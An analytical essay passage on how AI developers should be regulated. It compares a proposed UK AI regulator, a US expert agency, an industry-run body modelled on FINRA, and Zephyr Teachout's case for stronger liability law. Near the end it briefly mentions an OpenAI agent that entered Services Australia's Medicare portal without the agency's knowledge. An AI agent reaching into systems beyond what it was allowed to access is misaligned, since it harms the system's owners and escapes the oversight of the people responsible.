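In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a dedicated AI regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports the group's reasoning that the AI Security Institute has the technical skill to find dangers but depends on companies' cooperation and has no link to enforcement. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, adds that the AI Security Institute can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot make it do so.

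The argument fits the British evidence well. The FCA, Ofcom and the medicines regulator each deal with some uses of a model, but none can order a developer to correct it for every user, as the proposed regulator could. The new regulator would resemble the EU's AI Office, but would also set conditions that a developer must meet before release. Its strongest sanction, however, would be to keep a model out of Britain. The parliamentary committee observes that American and Chinese companies, beyond the UK's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. A developer might accept the loss of British customers, and anyone could still download a Chinese open-weight model. A UK regulator would have more influence if it acted with the EU, which is a much larger market.

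*New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), an earlier Ada Lovelace Institute study of British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, also explains why a new body need not replace the existing ones. It concluded that AI oversight needs independent institutions with money and legal powers, built on top of data protection and equality law. It recommended monitoring products after release and creating an ombudsman-style service for people with complaints, which the saver currently lacks if he uses the developer's own app. It also warned that regulators do worse when they must promote innovation or growth alongside safety. The warning is fair for medicines and financial regulators, and it would apply equally to a new AI regulator if ministers gave it a duty to promote growth.

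Ramzanali and Lenhart also want the United States to create an expert agency, but for a wider reason. They say governments build up "regulatory debt" when they stretch laws written for other industries instead of passing suitable ones, much as engineers build up "technical debt" when they keep patching bad code. They argue that Congress never properly regulated data brokers, cloud computing, search engines or app stores, all of which AI developers now depend on. Their agency would therefore enforce rules on competition and data protection as well as safety tests.

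The order against Anthropic worked quickly but left no published rule for the next case. The GDPR's general rules reached ChatGPT four months after its launch and DeepSeek's chatbot within weeks of its becoming popular, long before the AI Act's powers over models came into force, so a broad old law can work well. The gaps are worst where a statute depends on a product's purpose or on the kind of service a company runs, as the rules for medical devices and British online safety do. A single agency could close those gaps, but it would have to learn how hospitals and banks use models, which their existing regulators already know.

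Ramzanali and Lenhart are also sceptical of one alternative, an industry-run body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it in the summer of 2026, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal securities statutes under the supervision of the SEC. An AI version would have no comparable safety law to enforce, because Congress has not passed one, and no agency to check its work.

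Zephyr Teachout, who opposes antitrust immunity for developers, also distrusts their motives for wanting a regulator of their own. She argues in The Capitol Forum that investors and executives have strong reasons to escape existing law, because immunity could be worth trillions of dollars and new regulators are easier to control than old ones. She points to the internet companies, which were shielded for three decades from most lawsuits over what their users posted. She would strengthen liability, consumer and criminal law, make it easier for victims and whistleblowers to sue, and add new safety laws.

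The June order supports her warning about capture, since one cabinet secretary could switch two models off and private talks could bring them back. With many enforcers, including state attorneys general and private claimants, a developer cannot settle everything with one official. She is less convincing about how well existing law deters catastrophe. She expects that a company that had to disclose such risks before selling shares would lose its investors and never build the product. But AI developers have publicly warned of disaster for years, and investors have still given them billions. Liability also depends on a victim who can identify the developer and prove what went wrong. Services Australia, for example, did not know that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal until OpenAI told it.

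The argument over "new law" makes Teachout's disagreement with the Ada Lovelace Institute and with Ramzanali and Lenhart look larger than it is, because none of them would give up existing protections in exchange for a regulator. The conflict is with proposals that would. A federal licensing law that overrode state law could, depending on its wording, block the consumer protection suits that Florida, Arkansas and other states have brought against OpenAI, and a developer could then cite its licence if another state tried to sue.
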